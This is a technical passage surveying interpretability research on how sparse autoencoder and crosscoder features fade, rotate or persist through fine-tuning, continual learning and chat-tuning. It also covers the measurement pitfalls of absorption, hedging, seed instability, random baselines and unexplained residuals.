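To see what happens to a feature during further training, one has to find the same feature before and after. Two separate SAEs are awkward for this because each learns its own latents, and nothing matches them up. A crosscoder avoids the problem by training on the activations of both versions of the model at once. Its encoder combines the two activations for the same input into a single list of latent activities z. Its decoder has two directions for each latent, one per version. Leaving out constants, it rebuilds the activations as

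ĥ(before) = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

ĥ(after) = z₁w₁′ + z₂w₂′ + …

Comparing wᵢ with wᵢ′ then shows how the feature's direction has changed. In the earlier example of French and tennis, a crosscoder would have one French latent with the directions (1, 0) and (0.82, −0.24), which show both the fading and the rotation. The angle between them is meaningful only if both versions of the model use the same coordinates, which is a reasonable assumption when one was fine-tuned from the other. Two unrelated models could represent French identically except for a rotation of the whole space.

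Masip and colleagues used this method on a small vision transformer with six layers and a width of 128. The network learned five CIFAR-10 tasks in sequence, each with its own output layer: telling dogs from trucks, cats from cars, horses from birds, frogs from deer, and planes from ships. After the last task, the researchers trained a crosscoder with 192 latents on the activations of all five versions of the network, so each latent had five directions, one per version. For each task, they followed the five most important latents, measuring importance as how well a latent predicted the right class multiplied by how strongly the output layer relied on it.

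In the last layer, the directions of these latents grew longer while the network learned the task and shrank as it learned later ones. Accuracy on the old task also fell. Overlap, calculated after scaling all directions to the same length, stayed about the same, so fading seemed to matter more than overlap. The latents remained active during later tasks but predicted different things, which is close to the worst case in the feature-reader model. Many responded to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass.

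Masip and colleagues then tested whether accuracy had fallen only because the old output layers no longer matched the features' current directions. For each old task, they built a new readout by summing the current directions of its five latents, weighted by their original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task but helped only marginally on the others. The first task's directions had also grown longer during the second task, probably because cats and cars require much the same features as dogs and trucks.

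They take the failed repairs as evidence that fading was the main cause of forgetting. But fading alone doesn't necessarily destroy information, and the repair could have failed because five latents didn't capture everything the original output layer used. A feature's own direction also isn't always the best one for reading it out. Fitting a new linear classifier to the activations, as Lanzillotta and colleagues did, would be a stronger test.

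The balance between fading and overlap also depended on the set-up. When all ten classes shared one output layer, the directions shortened less and their overlap increased more. In two earlier layers of the original network, the directions became longer and their capacities rose as new tasks arrived. Previous studies had found that those layers barely change, so Masip and colleagues treat this result as tentative.

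### Base models and chat models

Crosscoders can also show what changes when a developer turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. A latent whose direction has a substantial length in the chat model and a length near zero in the base model looks like a feature that fine-tuning created. An ordinary crosscoder produced 3,176 such chat-only latents, but most represented something that the base model also had.

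The cause is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies each latent's activity by the sum of the lengths of its base and chat directions. If a feature is weaker in the base model, keeping a base direction for it may increase the penalty by more than it reduces the error, in which case training shrinks that direction to zero. The crosscoder can also split a shared feature into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent without increasing the penalty. One latent with length 1 in both models has the same penalty as two latents that are always active together, one with length 1 in the chat model and the other with length 1 in the base model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

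To detect such latents, they found the multiple of a chat-only latent's contribution that best fits the base model's activations, then divided it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. The ratio is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both models have equally. They applied this test separately to the part of the base activation that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. Most of the 3,176 latents failed the test.

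BatchTopK, a different way of enforcing sparsity, largely solved the problem. It keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of inputs, here about 100 per input, and doesn't penalise length. Most of the chat-only latents it produced passed the test. They responded to things like false statements by the user, requests for harmful instructions and questions about the model's own experiences. One was more than three times as active for "When were you scared?" as for "When are people scared?". About 40% were active mainly on the special tokens that mark whose turn it is to speak.

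Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the chat model's behaviour the latents account for. They added latents to the base model's activation, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and compared the predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. Adding all the latents removed 78% of the difference in predictions over nine tokens near the start of the response, and 59% over whole responses. They then ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific BatchTopK latents by the difference between their two lengths. Near the start of responses, the top half removed 50% of the difference in predictions and the bottom half 6%. In the ordinary crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the latents that reduced this difference most.

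Over whole responses, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the difference between the base and chat models than all the latents together. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs. Latents that exist only in the base model would be the most interesting for studying forgetting, but Minder and colleagues concentrated on the chat-only ones.

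The shrinkage they found could also make fading look worse than it is, because the penalty shortens a feature's direction further once the feature matters less. Masip and colleagues let only six latents be active at a time and used only a weak penalty on length, so the effect on their vision transformer was probably small, though they didn't test for it.

### Latents reserved for differences

Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder tends to learn shared features first, because a shared latent reduces the error for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore divided the dictionary in advance, so that some latents could rebuild only the first model's activations, some only the second's, and the rest both. In a toy model with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive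 concepts than ordinary crosscoders did, but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one.

They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the latents for differences between the models. Nobody knows which features are truly exclusive to one model, so they scored exclusivity from 1 to 5. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and pushed each model's activations along its own version of the direction. A Claude model then judged how similar the two effects were. A score of 5 means the translated direction had a completely different effect from the original.

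Scores for the reserved latents clustered towards 5. In an ordinary crosscoder, many of the 500 latents that leaned most towards each model scored only 1. Those that leaned most towards Llama still had, on average, 11% of their total length in Qwen. Scores for shared latents were nearly the same in both designs.

The reserved latents included one in Qwen that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama that controlled claims of American superiority. A high score is good evidence of a difference in behaviour but weaker evidence that the other model lacks the concept, because that model might store the concept in a form a linear map can't translate.

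Fine-tuning on a narrow topic is harder to study because it changes only a small part of the activation, which a crosscoder can ignore at little cost. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the latents for differences and added a second term to the loss. It requires these latents to predict the change in activation between the two models:

‖(h′ − h) − Σ zᵢ(wᵢ′ − wᵢ)‖²

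Here h and h′ are the activations before and after fine-tuning, and the sum leaves out the shared latents. Kassem and colleagues tried this on ten models, each fine-tuned to have one unusual trait, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. They examined only the three reserved latents that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model. Pushing the model along these directions strengthened or weakened the trait more reliably than earlier SAE-based methods did, and worked about as well as methods that compare activations without an SAE.

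In both designs, the researchers choose how many latents to reserve. The number of exclusive latents therefore doesn't measure how many differences there are between two models, just as dictionary size doesn't measure the number of features.

### Holding features steady

If forgetting comes from changes to old features, preventing those changes should preserve old abilities. In *SAE-FD*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on TRACE, a series of eight tasks that includes judging financial news, completing code and simplifying German text. After each task, they stored the model's activations on 200 examples. While the model learned the next task, they passed the stored and current activations for these examples through an SAE trained on the original model. They penalised changes in the overall pattern of latents and in the strength of the latents that had been active.

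In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 18.5 points without protection and by 0.5 points with this method. They fell by 6.0 points with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that penalises changes to the weights an old task relied on. The best of the other methods, GORP, restricts the directions in which weights can change and lost 0.7 points. Many of the scores for other methods come from earlier papers with different training schedules, so small differences mean little.

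A comparison within the study is more informative. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping the raw activations steady, without an SAE:

| Model | Points lost, raw activations held steady | Points lost, SAE features held steady |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The SAE helped in both models, but EWC reportedly lost 15.6 points in Vicuna, so most of the protection there came from keeping activations steady, with or without the SAE. The penalty's strength also mattered. LLaMA-2 lost 2.4 points when the strength was fixed, but only 0.5 when it was adjusted throughout training.

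In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran more of the competing methods themselves. One version of their own method stores activations from 200 sequences per task and penalises a latent only when it moves more than a set amount from its stored value. The other version stores no old data. It records which latents the new task uses and which others have similar directions, then penalises changes in the rest. Both versions also require the latents that the new task uses to change by a minimum amount, so that the model doesn't avoid the penalty by learning nothing.

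The table shows their results for Gemma 2 9B on TRACE and on ten biomedical tasks. "Kept" is the average share of a task's original score that remained at the end, and "final" is the average final score, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | TRACE: kept | TRACE: final | Biomedical: kept | Biomedical: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 69% | 0.38 | 75% | 0.48 |
| EWC | 90% | 0.52 | 75% | 0.48 |
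| SAE, no stored data | 93% | 0.54 | 81% | 0.50 |
| Replay of 10% of old examples | 93% | 0.54 | – | – |
| SAE-FD | 96% | 0.57 | 83% | 0.52 |
| SAE with stored activations | 97% | 0.56 | 93% | 0.62 |
| Separate added weights for each task (O-LoRA) | 97% | 0.63 | 86% | 0.51 |

Storing activations worked better than ordinary replay on TRACE, though the gap in final scores was small. The biomedical result is much more impressive, but that comparison leaves out ordinary replay. Without stored data, the advantage over EWC on TRACE was no larger than the variation between training runs.

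Ning and colleagues attribute the weakness of EWC to superposition. If one weight serves many concepts, protecting it for one task also restricts the others. They found that EWC-style protection restricted other tasks' features 91–96% as strongly as the protected task's own features, compared with 43–61% when they protected SAE features. They could also distinguish task-relevant SAE latents from the rest fairly well, but did no better than chance with neurons.

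The experiments also suggest where old knowledge survives. In the version with stored activations, the penalty on old features applied only at layer 31 of Gemma's 42 layers. The later layers were free to change, yet the model kept 97% of its scores on TRACE. If forgetting came from changes in how those layers used unchanged features, a penalty at layer 31 could not have prevented it. So most of the forgetting in this model probably came from changes to the activations that reached layer 31.

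It is less clear that the knowledge lies in individual SAE features. The version with stored activations holds every latent steady on old inputs, which is close to holding the whole activation steady. Zhang and colleagues did the latter without an SAE and prevented much of the forgetting. The version without stored data is more selective, so its success would be better evidence for individual features. But on TRACE with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it kept 93% of the original scores while EWC kept 97%, and its final scores were slightly higher only because the model had learned the new tasks better.

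## How far can these measurements be trusted?

Holding SAE latents steady can preserve old abilities, but a latent doesn't always correspond to one feature of the model. It may fail to activate on inputs where the model represents the feature, or its direction may contain part of another feature. Some latents also appear in one SAE but not in another trained on the same model. These errors can make a feature look lost when the model has kept it, or hide a real loss.

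### Absorption

The word "short" starts with S, so whenever a model represents that word, the feature "starts with S" should be active too. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that in cases like this, an SAE's latent for "starts with S" often stays off, and its latent for "short" represents both features.

They demonstrated this with four features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then allowed feature 1 to be active only together with feature 0, still on 5% of inputs. The latent for feature 0 now fired only when feature 1 was absent. The latent for feature 1 had a direction equal to the sum of the two features' directions, so it rebuilt both features by itself.

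The sparsity penalty causes this absorption because it favors lower total activity. With separate latents, the activities add up to 2 on the 5% of inputs with both features and to 1 on the 20% with feature 0 alone, an average of 0.30 over all inputs. With absorption, only one latent is active on each of these inputs, and the average falls to 0.25. If the SAE fixes its directions at length 1, the absorbing latent needs an activity of √2, which raises the average to 0.27, still below 0.30.

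The reconstruction is perfect in both cases. Chanin and colleagues prove that it also stays perfect at every intermediate degree of absorption, while the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. Partial absorption occurred when feature 0 varied in strength. Its latent then fired alongside feature 1, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. A good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has found the true features, because many dictionaries can fit the same activations equally well.

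In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to detect words starting with S but did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a small component for the initial S. Switching off this second latent made the model worse at naming the first letter, but not if the researchers had first removed that component. They found this effect, called absorption, in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs, with average rates of up to about 35%. Shi and colleagues caution that these rates cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

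Absorption can lead researchers to attribute a loss to the wrong feature. Suppose a crosscoder latent has the direction w₀ + w₁. If fine-tuning removes feature 0 from the model but leaves feature 1 unchanged, the latent's direction becomes w₁, which is 29% shorter and 45 degrees away. Someone who had labelled the latent "feature 1" would wrongly report that feature 1 had faded and rotated.

### Hedging

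A dictionary with too few latents produces a different error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, they trained an SAE with a single latent on two features with perpendicular directions. Feature 1 was active on 25% of inputs, and feature 2 was active on a fifth of those and no others. Ideally the latent would have represented feature 1 alone, but it also contained feature 2, about a quarter as strongly.

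A short calculation gives the same proportion. If the latent's direction is w₁, the SAE misses feature 2 whenever that feature is active, so the expected squared error is 0.05. Leaving out constants, the error is lowest, at 0.038, when the direction is w₁ + 0.24w₂, scaled to length 1. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the mixed latent fires on exactly the same inputs as a pure one would.

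When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent contained a negative component of feature 2, and a stronger penalty again made no difference. The penalty helped only when the correlation was weak and positive, because the mixed latent then fired on additional inputs, which the penalty discouraged.

To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. If the old latents had contained parts of the newly represented features, their directions should have shifted accordingly. They shifted this way more than chance would predict in dictionaries of every size from 128 to 65,536 latents, though much less in the larger ones. In one test, a single added latent learned to detect style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most detected "rel", an attribute used to link to style sheets.

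| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A general latent is silent on some inputs | A latent's direction includes part of another feature |
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Features affected | One implies the other | Any correlated pair |
| Usually worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |

Toy networks themselves merge features that usually occur together, so an SAE latent that mixes such features may describe the network correctly. Shi and colleagues point out that deciding whether a mixed latent is correct or a mistake requires evidence about the model as well as the dictionary.

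Hedging can also look like rotation. In the one-latent example, suppose feature 2 is active on 80% of the inputs where feature 1 is active, instead of 20%. The best direction for the latent then moves by about 28 degrees, even though the model's feature directions haven't moved. A researcher who trains one SAE on old text and another on new text could mistake this shift for a change in the model.

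Both errors affect related concepts most. In the fine-tuning experiments with invented places, facts about similar-sounding places also did the most damage to old facts. SAEs are therefore least reliable for the features that researchers most need to track when they study forgetting.

### Splitting and random seeds

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, one Gemma SAE had separate latents for words starting with a small "l" and a capital "L". Such splitting can reveal real detail, but the training objective may also favour it where there is none. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data formed two clusters. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two.

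The results also depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs with 3,072 latents each from different seeds and found a close match in the second for 94% of the first SAE's latents. Even at that rate, about 180 latents would seem to have disappeared, although the model had not changed. Other experiments found much less agreement between seeds.

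Individual latents may be unstable even when the information they carry is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction (Shi and colleagues also report these results). The unstable latents mostly responded to rare surface patterns, but together they occupied much the same subspace in each run. So if a latent disappears after fine-tuning, the model may still have the information in that subspace.

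### The theory of atomic features

In October 2026 Peng and colleagues proposed that this variation is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features, which they call atoms. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K out of M atoms, whose directions are suitable for sparse recovery. If the data contain varied enough combinations of atoms, the dictionary of atoms is nearly impossible to replace. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least 2K latents at once.

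Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the model has atoms. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle": a well-trained dictionary with m latents recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms after the m-th most common. Enlarging the dictionary lowers this threshold, so rarer atoms are recovered too. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows as √m, so doubling it takes a dictionary four times as large. The proof requires the right sparsity setting and doesn't guarantee that the dictionary will separate atoms that always occur together.

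One test of the theory used SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The same comparison for principal components gave a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%.

The theory also predicts that general features lost through splitting should return in large enough dictionaries. This happened for words starting with "a". The table shows how often the best latent for an initial "a" fired on words with each of three beginnings.

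| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The largest SAEs also had four times as many active latents per text as the smallest. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs the same number, the dip disappeared. The tight limit therefore seems to have caused the dip, which fits the explanation of absorption.

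These results are evidence against the view that SAE latents are arbitrary, but the matching rule is loose. Two directions matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.71 with each of them. A latent could therefore count as persisting even if another feature had mixed into it. Nobody has yet repeated the test on residual streams, where most studies of forgetting take their measurements.

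If the theory holds there too, claims about features that are common in the SAE's training text deserve more trust than claims about rare ones. If the SAE is trained on new text, a feature such as French could disappear from its list just because that text contains less French.

### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE that scores well has found real features. They first created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, which is consistent with the recovery principle.

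This was a hard test because it left few dimensions to spare. For these numbers, k log(N/k) is about 100, the same as the number of dimensions. But the task wasn't impossible, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B in which each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs:

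| Evaluation | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near their random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a latent's activity from a written description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high score on any of these evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found directions the model itself uses. This applies especially to convincing written descriptions of latents, which are the basis for many claims about individual latents.

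However, the constrained SAEs had learned a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point, while random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only 0.02. The encoder, which determines when each latent fires, was also free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Detecting a concept with one latent still worked as well as in an ordinary SAE, perhaps because at least one of the 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance.

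Other tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with fixed random directions were much worse at controlling a known circuit in GPT-2 small. They also describe experiments by Karvonen and colleagues on chess, where the correct board position is known. SAEs trained on a chess-playing transformer scored up to 0.85 at reconstructing the board, against 0.01 for SAEs trained on the same architecture with random weights. Linear probes on the trained model reached 0.98, so the SAEs missed some of what it represented.

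The entropy-based count of features also needs to be compared with the count for a random network. An SAE will divide activations into many latents whether or not the network has learned anything, so a count above one feature per dimension means little by itself. Methods that reduce forgetting by holding latents steady need to be compared with a version that holds random directions steady. If that version protected old abilities equally well, the benefit would come from keeping activations steady and not from finding the right features.

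### The unexplained remainder

The reconstruction ĥ never matches the activation h exactly. Shi and colleagues quote a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. For a dictionary with n latents, the unexplained share of the variance is about

0.186 + 2.708 / n^0.317

This gives 25% unexplained variance for 131,072 latents and 22% for a million. At 25%, the typical error is half the typical activation's distance from the average. The constant suggests that even an enormous dictionary would leave about 19% unexplained, though this is an extrapolation and other methods might do better.

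The remainder could contain rare features that have no latent yet, features that are active too often for a sparse code, and errors that the SAE itself introduces, such as estimates that the sparsity penalty has made too small. It isn't pure noise, because a linear formula can predict much of its size from the activation, and larger SAEs tend to fail on the same passages as smaller ones.

A small share of the variance can have a large effect on behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues in which one component contained only 6–7% of the variance of a concept's vector. Swapping it for the matching component of another concept put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in only 5%. This component didn't come from an SAE's remainder, but the result shows why an SAE that explains most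 of the variance may still miss something that affects behaviour.

A feature in the remainder, h − ĥ, could fade without any latent changing, and a feature that has no latent after fine-tuning may still be present. Researchers can check for a particular feature by training a linear probe on the remainder.

### Interference that angles do not show

Studies of forgetting often measure overlap by the angles between latents' directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that this leaves out how the latents are used. They define the effective interference between two latents as the product of three quantities:

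(wᵢ · wⱼ) × (share of inputs on which both are active) × (average product of their strengths on those inputs)

Two latents that never fire together have an effective interference of zero, even if their dot product is 0.5. If their dot product is only 0.1 but they fire together on a tenth of inputs, each at strength 2, their effective interference is 0.1 × 0.1 × (2 × 2) = 0.04. A pair with the same dot product that fires together a hundredth as often, but with each latent firing ten times as strongly, also has an effective interference of 0.04.

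When Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, the overlap between directions rose across the whole dictionary, but effective interference fell from its peak. Training had mainly reduced the overlap between latents that were active together. A rise in average overlap after fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that features interfere with each other more.

The angles also depended on the SAE's design. When the encoder had to use the same vectors as the decoder, the vectors of latents that often fired together were nearly at right angles. With a separate encoder, many of these vectors overlapped positively, and the encoder learned to filter out most of the interference. Comparisons before and after fine-tuning should therefore use the same type of SAE.

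The measure describes interactions between latents, so splitting and absorption can distort it too. Costa and Tolooshams call an interaction "constructive" whenever it is positive, even if it makes no reading more accurate.

### Controls for a claim about retention

Researchers should first test their method on a network whose features they know, where they can remove one feature and keep another. In a language model, labelled examples and a linear probe can replace known features. A probe can detect the initial S in "short" even when the SAE's latent for it does not activate. The labels also need checking. In the chess experiments, an early layer scored 0.52 at reconstructing the board, mainly because many pieces were still on their starting squares. Excluding those squares reduced the score to 0.01.

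Training several SAEs on the same text with different seeds shows how many latents disappear even when the model hasn't changed. Only losses beyond that number are evidence of forgetting. An SAE with random directions provides a similar baseline for scores. If it shows the same pattern of kept and lost latents, the pattern is little evidence about specific features.

The last control is to remove or strengthen the feature in the model, both before and after fine-tuning, and compare the effects on the model's output. This is needed because a latent can have the right direction and still not fire when it should. In a toy test that Shi and colleagues describe, 22 latents had directions very close to known features, but 2 of them stayed silent whenever their feature was present. In a poorly trained SAE, up to 17 stayed silent. If a probe still finds the feature but changing it no longer affects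 the behaviour it used to control, the problem is probably readout misalignment rather than loss of the feature.
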